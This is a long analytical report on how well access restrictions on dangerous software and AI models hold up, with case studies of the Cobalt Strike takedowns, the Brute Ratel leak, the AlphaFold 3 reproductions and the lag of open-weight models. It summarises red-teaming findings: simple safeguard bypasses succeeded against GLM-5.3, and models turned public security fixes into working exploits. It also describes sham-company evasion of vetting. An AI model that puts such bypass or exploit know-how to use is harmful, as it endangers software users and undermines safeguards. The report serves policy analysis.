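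The same rule formally removed an export category for AI model weights that BIS had created in January 2025 but never enforced. The government can still restrict particular models by direct order, as it did with Anthropic's in June. But its general rules now focus more on who rents many chips than on who receives a copy of a model.

### How much hosting shortens a leak

Hosting can stop an approved user from passing on the whole tool, if the user can't break into the server or export the tool in pieces. It does much less to stop people from using somebody else's access, and there is no good evidence that such leaks are rarer with hosted tools than with copies. Mythos, which was hosted, leaked on its first day, while LLaMA, which was distributed as copies, leaked after about a week.

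The main advantage is that the host can end the leak. For a tool that does more harm the longer someone uses it, a simple measure of exposure is:

total exposure = number of leaks × average length of each leak

Suppose an outsider gains access to a hosted tool and the owner cuts off that access after 16 days. A copy that stayed useful for three years would have given the outsider 1,095 days of use, almost 70 times as much. The difference would be even greater if the outsider shared the copy.

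This measure is misleading for tools that someone can misuse in a single session. A user who wants to calculate a critical mass or design a toxin may finish within an hour, so a host that reacts in 16 days will be too late. For these tools, the host has to check requests before it runs them or results before it releases them, even though this delays honest users.

For other tools, the length of a leak depends on how soon the host discovers it. Outsiders alerted UK Biobank to the Alibaba listings, and the Mythos group became public through a journalist's source, so both cases give little reason for confidence in the hosts' own monitoring. A host could rely less on luck by calling a random sample of users each month and asking them to explain their recent jobs, which would be difficult for someone who had lent out the account. If the host called 5 percent of users each month and always recognised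 a borrowed account, such an account would last 20 months on average. To reduce that to four months, the host would have to call a quarter of its users each month.

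## Can a leaked tool be recalled?

A company that hosts its tool can end a leak by closing an account. If the software has leaked as a file, the owner can't delete other people's copies but can sometimes make them hard to use. The owner of Cobalt Strike, an adversary simulator, sells it only to vetted customers, but criminals have used unlicensed copies for more than a decade. Since 2023, the owner has been trying to make those copies hard to use. Brute Ratel, a rival product whose seller also vets customers, leaked too, but few criminals seem to have adopted it at first.

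### Why criminals want adversary simulators

A company that wants to test its defences can hire a "red team", specialists who attack its network with permission. After breaking into one computer, the team finds out how far a real intruder could get, for example whether they could reach other machines or remove files unnoticed. Cobalt Strike, a tool for this later stage, places a small program called a Beacon on a computer, and the Beacon takes instructions from a server that the team controls.

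Criminals who have broken into a network want to do the same things as the tool's legitimate users. Britain's National Crime Agency says the training guides and videos that come with the legal product let criminals use it with little skill or money. A gang with a pirated copy gets professional software without writing or maintaining it.

According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra vets buyers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. Most criminal users never face these checks because they use stolen and altered older versions. It is unclear how many of those copies originally came from approved customers.

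In 2021, attackers got into Ireland's public health service by sending an employee a malicious spreadsheet. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* describes how they used an unlicensed copy of Cobalt Strike and spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80 percent of the IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people had to go offline.

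Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families that criminals spread with Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The figure counts attacks by those families, so some may not have involved Cobalt Strike. Microsoft also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use unlicensed copies of the tool.

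### The campaign by Fortra and Microsoft

Fortra had for some time been asking file-sharing sites to remove pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. It could also identify many of the servers run by criminals but had no effective way to get them shut down. Microsoft's investigators kept finding the tool in ransomware attacks by different gangs. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike* (2024), staff from both companies explain why they targeted the shared tool instead of one gang at a time. The Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which healthcare organisations warn each other about threats, joined them.

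On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised the three partners to disrupt the servers and internet domains behind the unlicensed copies. Their case relied partly on copyright, as UK Biobank's takedown notices do. American law protects hosting companies much less against copyright claims than against many other claims over what their customers do. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, said the process was much faster with the court order than with ordinary notices, and that no American host had contested the order.

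Microsoft first collected the addresses of suspected servers from its antivirus software and from companies that scan the internet. An automated system then contacted each server, obtained a sample of the software and read an identifying mark tied to the licence. Some marks were obviously fake. For the rest, only Fortra could say whether it had issued the licence, and whether the customer had since lost control of it. If the copy was illegitimate, the system emailed the host, using one of more than 30 templates for different countries. It sent a couple of thousand emails a day.

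Fortra's vetting failed to keep the tool from criminals, but it was still useful afterward. Because Fortra knew who its approved customers were, Microsoft could demand the removal of thousands of servers without shutting down lawful security tests.

Police also ran an operation called Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) dates it to 24–28 June 2024. Investigators flagged 690 IP addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86 percent) were offline by the end of the week. The agency announced no arrests. Anyone who lost a server could rent another and install the same copy of Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft had said from the start that it expected criminals to try this.

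### What the 80 percent figure measures

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. It did not explain how it had counted them, but the companies' earlier statements help:

| Date | Source | Unlicensed copies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | Microsoft | About 1,000 active servers a day |
| July 2023 | Microsoft | 25 percent fewer servers worldwide, 50 percent fewer in the United States |
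| August 2024 | Microsoft's lead investigator | "A couple hundred" servers a day |
| August 2024 | Fortra's Bob Erdman | More than 50 percent fewer active systems |
| March 2025 | Fortra | 80 percent fewer copies |

ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reports that the 80 percent refers to copies seen daily. It is therefore probably based on a count of active servers, like Microsoft's, and a fall from 1,000 to 200 would match it. The count would not include pirated copies sitting unused on criminals' laptops or servers that scans can't find. Fortra and Microsoft also did the counting themselves, and both wanted the campaign to look successful.

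The Microsoft figures for July 2023 are the best evidence that the campaign itself made a difference. The court order applied directly only in the United States, and the number of servers fell twice as steeply there as it did worldwide. But some of the American servers may have moved abroad. Erdman said in 2024 that the remaining servers had shifted to a smaller part of the world, which made it easier for defenders to know where attacks might come from.

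A daily count can also fall without any criminal giving up. On average:

active servers = new servers per day × days each one stays online

If criminals set up 20 servers a day and each lasts 50 days, 1,000 are active at any time. If faster takedowns cut the average life to 10 days, only 200 are active, even though criminals still set up 20 a day. Fortra reports that the average time from detecting a server to taking it down is now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. It doesn't give the earlier average, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 80 percent drop came from shorter server lives and how much from fewer new servers.

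Shorter server lifetimes hinder criminals, who lose contact with the computers they have infected and have to start again. But many attacks are quick. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports in its annual *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that attackers who announced themselves in 2025, usually with a ransom note, had been inside the network for a median of seven days. A server that survives for two weeks after detection could support such an attack from start to finish.

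### Did criminals stop or change tools?

Mandiant reported a much larger fall than Fortra did. It found Cobalt Strike Beacon in 28 percent of its investigations in 2021, 15 percent in 2022, 10 percent in 2023, 5 percent in 2024 and 2 percent in 2025. After five years as the malware Mandiant saw most often, Beacon dropped to fourth place.

The campaign can't explain the whole decline, because the share had nearly halved before the court order. If it had kept falling at its 2021–2022 rate, it would have reached about 2 percent in 2025 anyway. One year's fall is a weak basis for a forecast, but these figures alone don't show that the takedowns had any effect. Better detection may have mattered more. Microsoft's antivirus software treats every version of Cobalt Strike as malware, including licensed ones.

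Attackers kept breaking into networks. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 percent of its 2025 investigations, slightly more than the year before. Its investigators saw both criminals and spies using legitimate software and functions already on their victims' systems. These are harder to detect than a well-known attack tool.

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future gives a less encouraging count in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the attack-tool servers the company found in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Detections of Cobalt Strike declined only slightly, and much of the change in its share came from Recorded Future tracking more tools and from rival tools becoming more common. RedGuard's share rose from about 2 to 5 percent, and Supershell's from less than half a percent to more than 2 percent.

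These results are compatible with Mandiant's. Recorded Future compares attack tools with one another, while Mandiant counts how often each piece of malware appears in serious break-ins. Recorded Future's count may also include licensed servers, which the campaign does not target. And if Microsoft's count had already fallen to a couple of hundred by August 2024, most of the reduction came before the period when Recorded Future found a slight decline.

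Counts can also change suddenly. *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a sharp, brief rise in December 2025 on networks belonging to a newly established organisation. Censys did not accuse the organisation of malicious intent.

The most likely explanation is that many criminals switched tools and some kept using Cobalt Strike. Erdman told ITPro that attackers had changed their methods, as Fortra expected, and that more might move to other tools or to countries where Fortra and the police have less influence. These counts don't show whether the replacements made attacks slower or less damaging.

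The takedowns have to continue because the pirated files still exist. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, says the company is still finding and disrupting new Cobalt Strike servers. Fortra has made newer versions harder to pirate, but that doesn't affect copies of the old ones.

### Brute Ratel leaked, but few criminals used it

Chetan Nayak, a security specialist, made Brute Ratel to compete with Cobalt Strike. It first appeared in December 2020. The vetting mattered because he designed the tool to avoid detection by security software, which would make it attractive to criminals.

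According to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*, Nayak's team verified each buyer's business and work history and required an official business email address and domain. It accepted payment only by bank transfer, to ensure the money came from a legitimate source. If it discovered misuse, it could cancel the licence and help the police.

By the summer of 2022 criminals had found two ways round these checks. Some set up sham American companies. Most of the checks test only whether a business exists on paper, and a sham company can have its own domain, email address and bank account. Others bought licences from insiders, including disgruntled employees of real customers. Stricter checks on customers would not have prevented those sales, because the employers were genuine.

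In September 2022, an unlicensed version of Brute Ratel began to circulate among criminals, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Ratel C4* (2023). Nayak had insisted that nobody would be able to pirate the tool as they had Cobalt Strike. Ransomware gangs had already used it that summer, and many security specialists feared it would become the new favourite.

The security company Sophos rarely detected Brute Ratel in the months after it leaked. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher examined data from Sophos customers between September 2022 and March 2023. Excluding tests, he found fewer than 20 separate detections of Brute Ratel, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. Sophos's incident response team dealt with only two cases involving Brute Ratel in 2022.

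Gallagher offers several explanations. Criminals could get Cobalt Strike free and already knew how to use it, while sellers asked up to $4,000 for a recent version of Brute Ratel, $1,000 more than Nayak charged. Some criminals complained about Brute Ratel's interface. Nayak's updates may also have kept newer versions out of circulation.

The leak helped defenders. Someone in Ukraine had uploaded a full copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files, and these companies quickly updated their products to detect it. The tool's main attraction was that security software missed it, so the leaked version lost much of its value just as it became easy to get. A secret sale to one gang could have been more dangerous than the public leak.

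Sophos could have missed some attacks. Its products sometimes blocked Brute Ratel as generic malware before identifying it, and skilled attackers may have avoided networks that Sophos protected. The finding is also more than three years old. Recorded Future ranked Brute Ratel among the 20 attack tools with the most servers in 2025, and the tool was one of the three that most often affected victims in Hong Kong. Its use has probably grown, although Cobalt Strike remains far more common.

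The case shows that a leaked tool won't necessarily be used. People who get it also have to prefer it to what they already have, learn to operate it and get results from it. Hobbyists were eager for LLaMA, but Brute Ratel was competing with a free and familiar product. An owner estimating the harm from a leak should therefore ask what the tool adds to the free alternatives.

But a small number of users can do serious harm. Most of the confirmed attacks with Brute Ratel came from well-resourced groups with specific targets. The Polish government found the tool in an espionage campaign that it linked to Russian intelligence. If a nuclear simulation code leaked, its use by one capable weapons programme would matter more than a thousand downloads by curious people.

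### When recall can work

Fortra's partial success depended on features of Cobalt Strike that many simulation tools lack. The table compares Cobalt Strike with a copy of MCNP and a biological AI model, both running on computers with no internet connection.

| Condition | Cobalt Strike | MCNP offline | Biological AI model offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool contacts a server that outsiders can find | Usually | No | No |
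| Defenders can recognise it in use | Usually | Only if the user publishes | No, though its designs may be recognisable |
| The owner can tell which copies are unlicensed | Yes, from its licence records | Only after finding the user | Only after finding the user |
| Hosting companies obey notices | Most do | Relevant only to files posted online | Relevant only to files posted online |
| Old versions lose value | Yes, as defences improve | Very slowly | Partly, as better models appear |

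The first condition matters most, because without a signal the owner doesn't know where to send a notice. Cobalt Strike has to communicate across the internet to be useful to an attacker, but MCNP just reads one text file and writes another, all on one machine. RSICC could ask a website to take down a posted copy, but it couldn't find or disable one that a researcher had already downloaded.

A start-up check with a central server would signal that a copy of MCNP is in use, and might catch a careless student who keeps using it after graduation. It would do little to stop a military laboratory whose programmers can remove the check, and it would inconvenience legitimate users on isolated networks.

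How a leaked tool ages is almost as important. An old version of Cobalt Strike gets less useful because security companies study it and improve their products. The physics that MCNP simulates doesn't change, so a critical mass calculated correctly with it 20 years ago is still correct. That may be one reason Iranian researchers kept using an old variant of the code. RSICC can withhold improvements from unlicensed users, but those users may not need them.

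A biological model is somewhere in between. Scientists lose interest in an old model when a better one appears, but a dangerous design from the old model remains just as dangerous. Only better defences, such as a vaccine against it, would make the design less useful to an attacker.

The user of a biological model does become visible later, when ordering DNA. The DNA company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model produced the sequence, much as a network's defenders can block a Beacon. But its screening may miss an AI-altered design, as Twist and Microsoft found, and the company may not get another chance to stop the order, whereas Fortra can search for the same pirated copy again.

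## How soon do unrestricted equivalents appear?

Fortra can keep shutting down servers that run pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, but it can do nothing about a criminal who switches to a free tool. Confinement protects people only until outsiders can get a substitute:

useful life of a restriction = time until a serious leak or an adequate substitute, whichever comes first

In the earlier example of 500 holders, the first leak came after two years on average. If that leak made the tool available to everyone and nobody could build a substitute for 20 years, perfect security would extend the restriction by 18 years. If a substitute appeared after six months, the restriction would last a little over five months on average, and perfect security would add about three weeks. Better vetting can therefore prolong the restriction far more when a tool is hard to replace.

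### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins together with the DNA, drugs and other molecules that attach to them. At first, Google DeepMind offered it only through a website, for noncommercial work and with a daily limit on jobs. DeepMind published the paper in *Nature* without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining that they could not check or build on the work. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, but other groups were already rebuilding the model.

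| Date | What happened | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 and opened its server | Anyone, online, for noncommercial work |
| 9 September 2024 | The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 | Anyone online; downloads were at first for noncommercial use only |
| 11 November 2024 | DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, with weights on request | Academics, for noncommercial work |
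| 17 November 2024 | Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, including the training code | Anyone, including companies |
| January 2025 | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its reproduction, Protenix, in a technical report | Anyone could download it |

Outsiders produced a comparable model in about four months. After about six months, drug companies, which could not get DeepMind's weights, had a free alternative they could download and retrain.

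Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77 percent of cases on a standard test called PoseBusters, against 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. The developers of Boltz-1 and Protenix also reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. Developers choose which results to publish, so an independent comparison is more useful. *FoldBench* (2025) compared all four models on 1,522 structures and found AlphaFold 3 the most accurate at most tasks. All four failed more than half the time when predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. The reproductions were therefore slightly worse than the original, though Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also predicts how tightly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not.

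The people who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had unusual advantages. DeepMind's paper described the method in detail, and the public Protein Data Bank holds most of the measured structures needed for training. DeepMind also gave a rich industry a reason to pay for a substitute by shutting out drug companies.

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) gives AlphaFold 3 as an example of the most capable biological models, which tend to have more safeguards than the rest. DeepMind checks who downloads the model's weights, but the open versions, such as Boltz-1, came without these access controls.

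### Most biological tools were never restricted

Developers never restricted access to most biological AI tools, so in most cases there is no delay to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises a survey that identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey team assessed 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

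That percentage is based on very few tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave 13 of the 57 tools its highest rating, "Red". The figure is therefore probably 8 out of 13, and a different decision about one tool would have changed it by almost eight percentage points. More usefully, the survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the most dangerous tools would be the hardest to get.

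Safeguards of any kind are rare. A widely repeated figure, that only 3 percent of 375 biological tools have any, probably comes from the dataset that Villalobos and Atanasov announced for the research group Epoch AI. They put the share at fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models. Epoch AI's newer *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and reports documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of them, or 1.4 percent without the leading general-purpose language models. AI software did most of the classification. People checked every model that the software flagged as having safeguards, so the count should include few false positives, but it could omit safeguards that the software missed.

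Even these safeguards may have little effect, since other people can sometimes restore capabilities that a developer removed by filtering the training data. Epoch AI did not assess how well any safeguard works. It shares its detailed safeguard data only with people who have a legitimate interest, which is a small example of controlled access.

Companies that make general-purpose AI are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. But these safeguards cover only the companies' own models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that none of the downloadable models tested refused even half of the dangerous biology questions, and that closed models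 are only about four months ahead of downloadable ones in capability.

### How far open AI models trail

The interval is easier to measure for general-purpose models, because several groups test closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the same tasks. An open-weight model's lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level and the open-weight model reaching it.

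Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on breaking into simulated networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the 32-step network, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months.

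Later results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, compares Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) report shorter lags for general ability.

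| Ability | Open models | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | About 5 months, from June to November 2026 |
| General | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
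| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days when the weights came out |

The estimated delay depends partly on the start and end dates used. By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi had grown from 64 to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open model. All these estimates use the closed models' release dates, although a company may have had an equally capable model privately for months beforehand. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

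A general score can also hide a longer lag in the ability that matters. An owner can best estimate how long a restriction on hacking tools will last from the hacking results. Even a constant lag can be a problem, because the models people can download keep improving. AISI found that the gap had stayed broadly the same between July and the Kimi test, but the best open model had become much better at attacking networks.

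Open models can also cost less. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on those networks, so its price is not a fair comparison for every task. But an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the best model.

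### How long Mythos Preview stayed out of reach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards against misuse. Ordinary users waited about two months for similar abilities, apart from the Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview on the first day.

For an attacker, Fable 5 is a substitute only if its safeguards fail. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways around several models' safeguards. These failed against Anthropic's protected models but worked against GLM-5.3 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, had known that the model could be dangerous. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its security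 controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. If they are right, this ability became available without effective safeguards less than six months after Anthropic restricted it. Fasano's team works for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when an open competitor looks reckless. However, AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

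Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview overall, because six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August announcement would be January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two models could have the same kind of ability without being equally good at it. AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, as the first open model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's new networks.

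### Open simulators in physics and social science

Substitutes have taken much longer to appear in physics. Los Alamos has worked on particle-transport methods since the 1940s. Geant4, an open particle-transport code, came out in 1998 from a collaboration based at CERN, the European physics laboratory. A group at MIT began OpenMC, another open code, in 2011. Like MCNP, OpenMC can calculate the multiplication factor k, and both can use the same public nuclear data.

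MCNP still has some advantages over OpenMC. It handles more kinds of particles, and its users have spent decades validating its results against experiments. A company that stores reactor fuel has to convince a regulator that its calculations are reliable, and this is easier with a code the regulator already knows. RSICC's customers also get training and support from people who know the program well.

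Engineers have free aerodynamics codes too. OpenFOAM has been open source since 2004, and Stanford University released SU2 in 2012. Researchers have extended both to hypersonic flow, in which the air gets so hot that its molecules break apart and react. But a designer needs wind-tunnel and flight measurements to check the codes' predictions, and governments keep many of those measurements secret.

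The record of purchases suggests that free codes were not an adequate replacement for everyone. Chinese missile institutes were still buying American engineering software through resellers after 2019, when OpenFOAM had been free for 15 years. Iranian researchers kept using MCNP although Geant4 was available. Some of this may be habit, since people like to keep the program they learned as students. But the Chinese institutes paid for products that exporters might be forbidden to sell them, so they presumably got something the free codes lacked, such as better support or more confidence in the results.

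No open software replaces the American nuclear stockpile codes as a whole, because outsiders still lack the underground test records. This restriction has remained in place for more than 30 years since the last of those tests, which is longer than many commercial programs last.

Open tools for simulating populations are already widely available. Concordia, Google DeepMind's library for simulating groups of AI agents, is free. Researchers have connected it to Mastodon, an open social network, to study how manipulation could affect an election. Another open program, OASIS, can simulate up to a million social media users.

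Stanford's bank of simulated Americans draws on long interviews with real people, which these programs lack. An open simulator with invented users would probably imitate particular people no better than Stanford's weaker agents, which had only a few demographic facts. A well-funded campaign could close this gap by doing its own interviews. Paying 1,052 people, as many as Stanford's team interviewed, $100 each for two hours with an AI interviewer would cost about $105,000.

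It is unclear how much the campaign would gain. A simulator that matches someone's survey answers may not predict what thousands of people will do after they see a rumour, and neither the open nor the restricted simulators have been validated much for such predictions.

### Does a substitute make restriction pointless?

People often argue that there is no reason to refuse someone a tool if they can get an equivalent elsewhere, because the refusal inconveniences honest researchers and the others use the substitute. This argument is convincing for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind may have commercial reasons to limit access to the model's weights, but since Boltz-1 appeared, the limits have done little to keep the model's capabilities from anyone.

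The argument is weaker when the substitute is noticeably worse. Suppose a free code predicts the heating of a spacecraft to within 30 percent, and a restricted one to within 10 percent. A student writing a thesis may not care about the difference, but an engineer with only the free code has to make the heat shield thicker or pay for more tests. If the same difference would add two years of testing to a missile programme, the restriction still delays the programme even though anyone can download the free code. An owner therefore has to know what a misuser could do with the better tool, which is harder than checking whether a substitute exists.

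Secret validation data can preserve this difference for a long time. Without measurements, a programmer can write a code with the right equations and still not know when its answers are wrong. In such cases, guarding the measurements may be more effective than guarding the program. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan to restrict new pathogen data follows the same reasoning. Epoch AI's review gives the plan some support, since it found that progress in biological models seems to depend more on data than on computing power. But it also found that 46 percent of the models come with their training data, so restricting data would come too late for many existing tools.

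A short restriction can also be useful if defenders use the time, as supporters of the delay view argue. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's vetted partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. This is the best evidence that a delay of a few months can be worthwhile, but it does not show how many of those flaws the partners would have found anyway, or whether a public release would have let many more defenders join the search.

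After a flaw is found, somebody also has to write the repair, send it out and persuade users to install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already visible in its public source code, into working attacks before users received the update. The model produced attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. When a fix is slow to reach users, attackers who have such a model can use the fix itself to find the flaw.

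In late October, people began calling a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. More disclosures could mean that defenders, attackers or, probably, both are finding old flaws faster. The number of unrepaired flaws would be a better measure of whether defenders used their head start well.

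In biology, a head start of about four months might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders, but it would rarely be enough to produce a new vaccine or medicine.

### AI that rebuilds software

People wrote most of the substitutes described above with little help from AI. AI agents can now do much more of this work, so the next substitutes may arrive sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from an industry body that AI companies set up, warns that general-purpose systems may increasingly be able to imitate parts of restricted biological tools by working from scientific papers, documentation, test datasets and open-source software.

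That is a forecast, and the Forum does not measure how much time an agent would save. The Firefox results are more concrete, although they concern a different task. They show that an AI model anyone can download can study public code, work out what a change means and produce a working program for about $1,000. Rebuilding a simulator is a longer job, but if the original's results on standard problems are public, an agent can check its own program against them, correct the errors and try again without waiting for a person.

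The saving depends on how much of the work is programming:

time to build a substitute = time to write the code + time to get the data + time to validate the results

Suppose a tool needs 24 months of programming, 6 months of data collection and 12 months of validation, 42 months in all. If AI cuts the programming time by 90 percent, the total falls to about 20 months. If collecting the data instead took ten years of experiments, the same help with programming would reduce the total from 13 years to a little over 11.

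AI may shorten the other stages too. Chan and colleagues describe automated laboratories that can already run parts of the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. But experiments still take time and materials, and an agent can't download measurements that a government has never released.

AI agents could also provide some of the support that free tools lack. The Frontier Model Forum cites evaluations in which agents chose suitable biological tools and operated them. A laboratory that once preferred a commercial package because its staff could phone an expert might now manage with an open one. This would help a small university as much as someone intending misuse, and it would weaken one reason people still want the restricted version.

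Source code secrecy is likely to be the first protection to lose value for owners. For example, RSICC's limits on MCNP's source code matter less if an AI agent can add the features a user wants to an open-source code. A restriction on unpublished test data would lose much less value, if the data have not already leaked.
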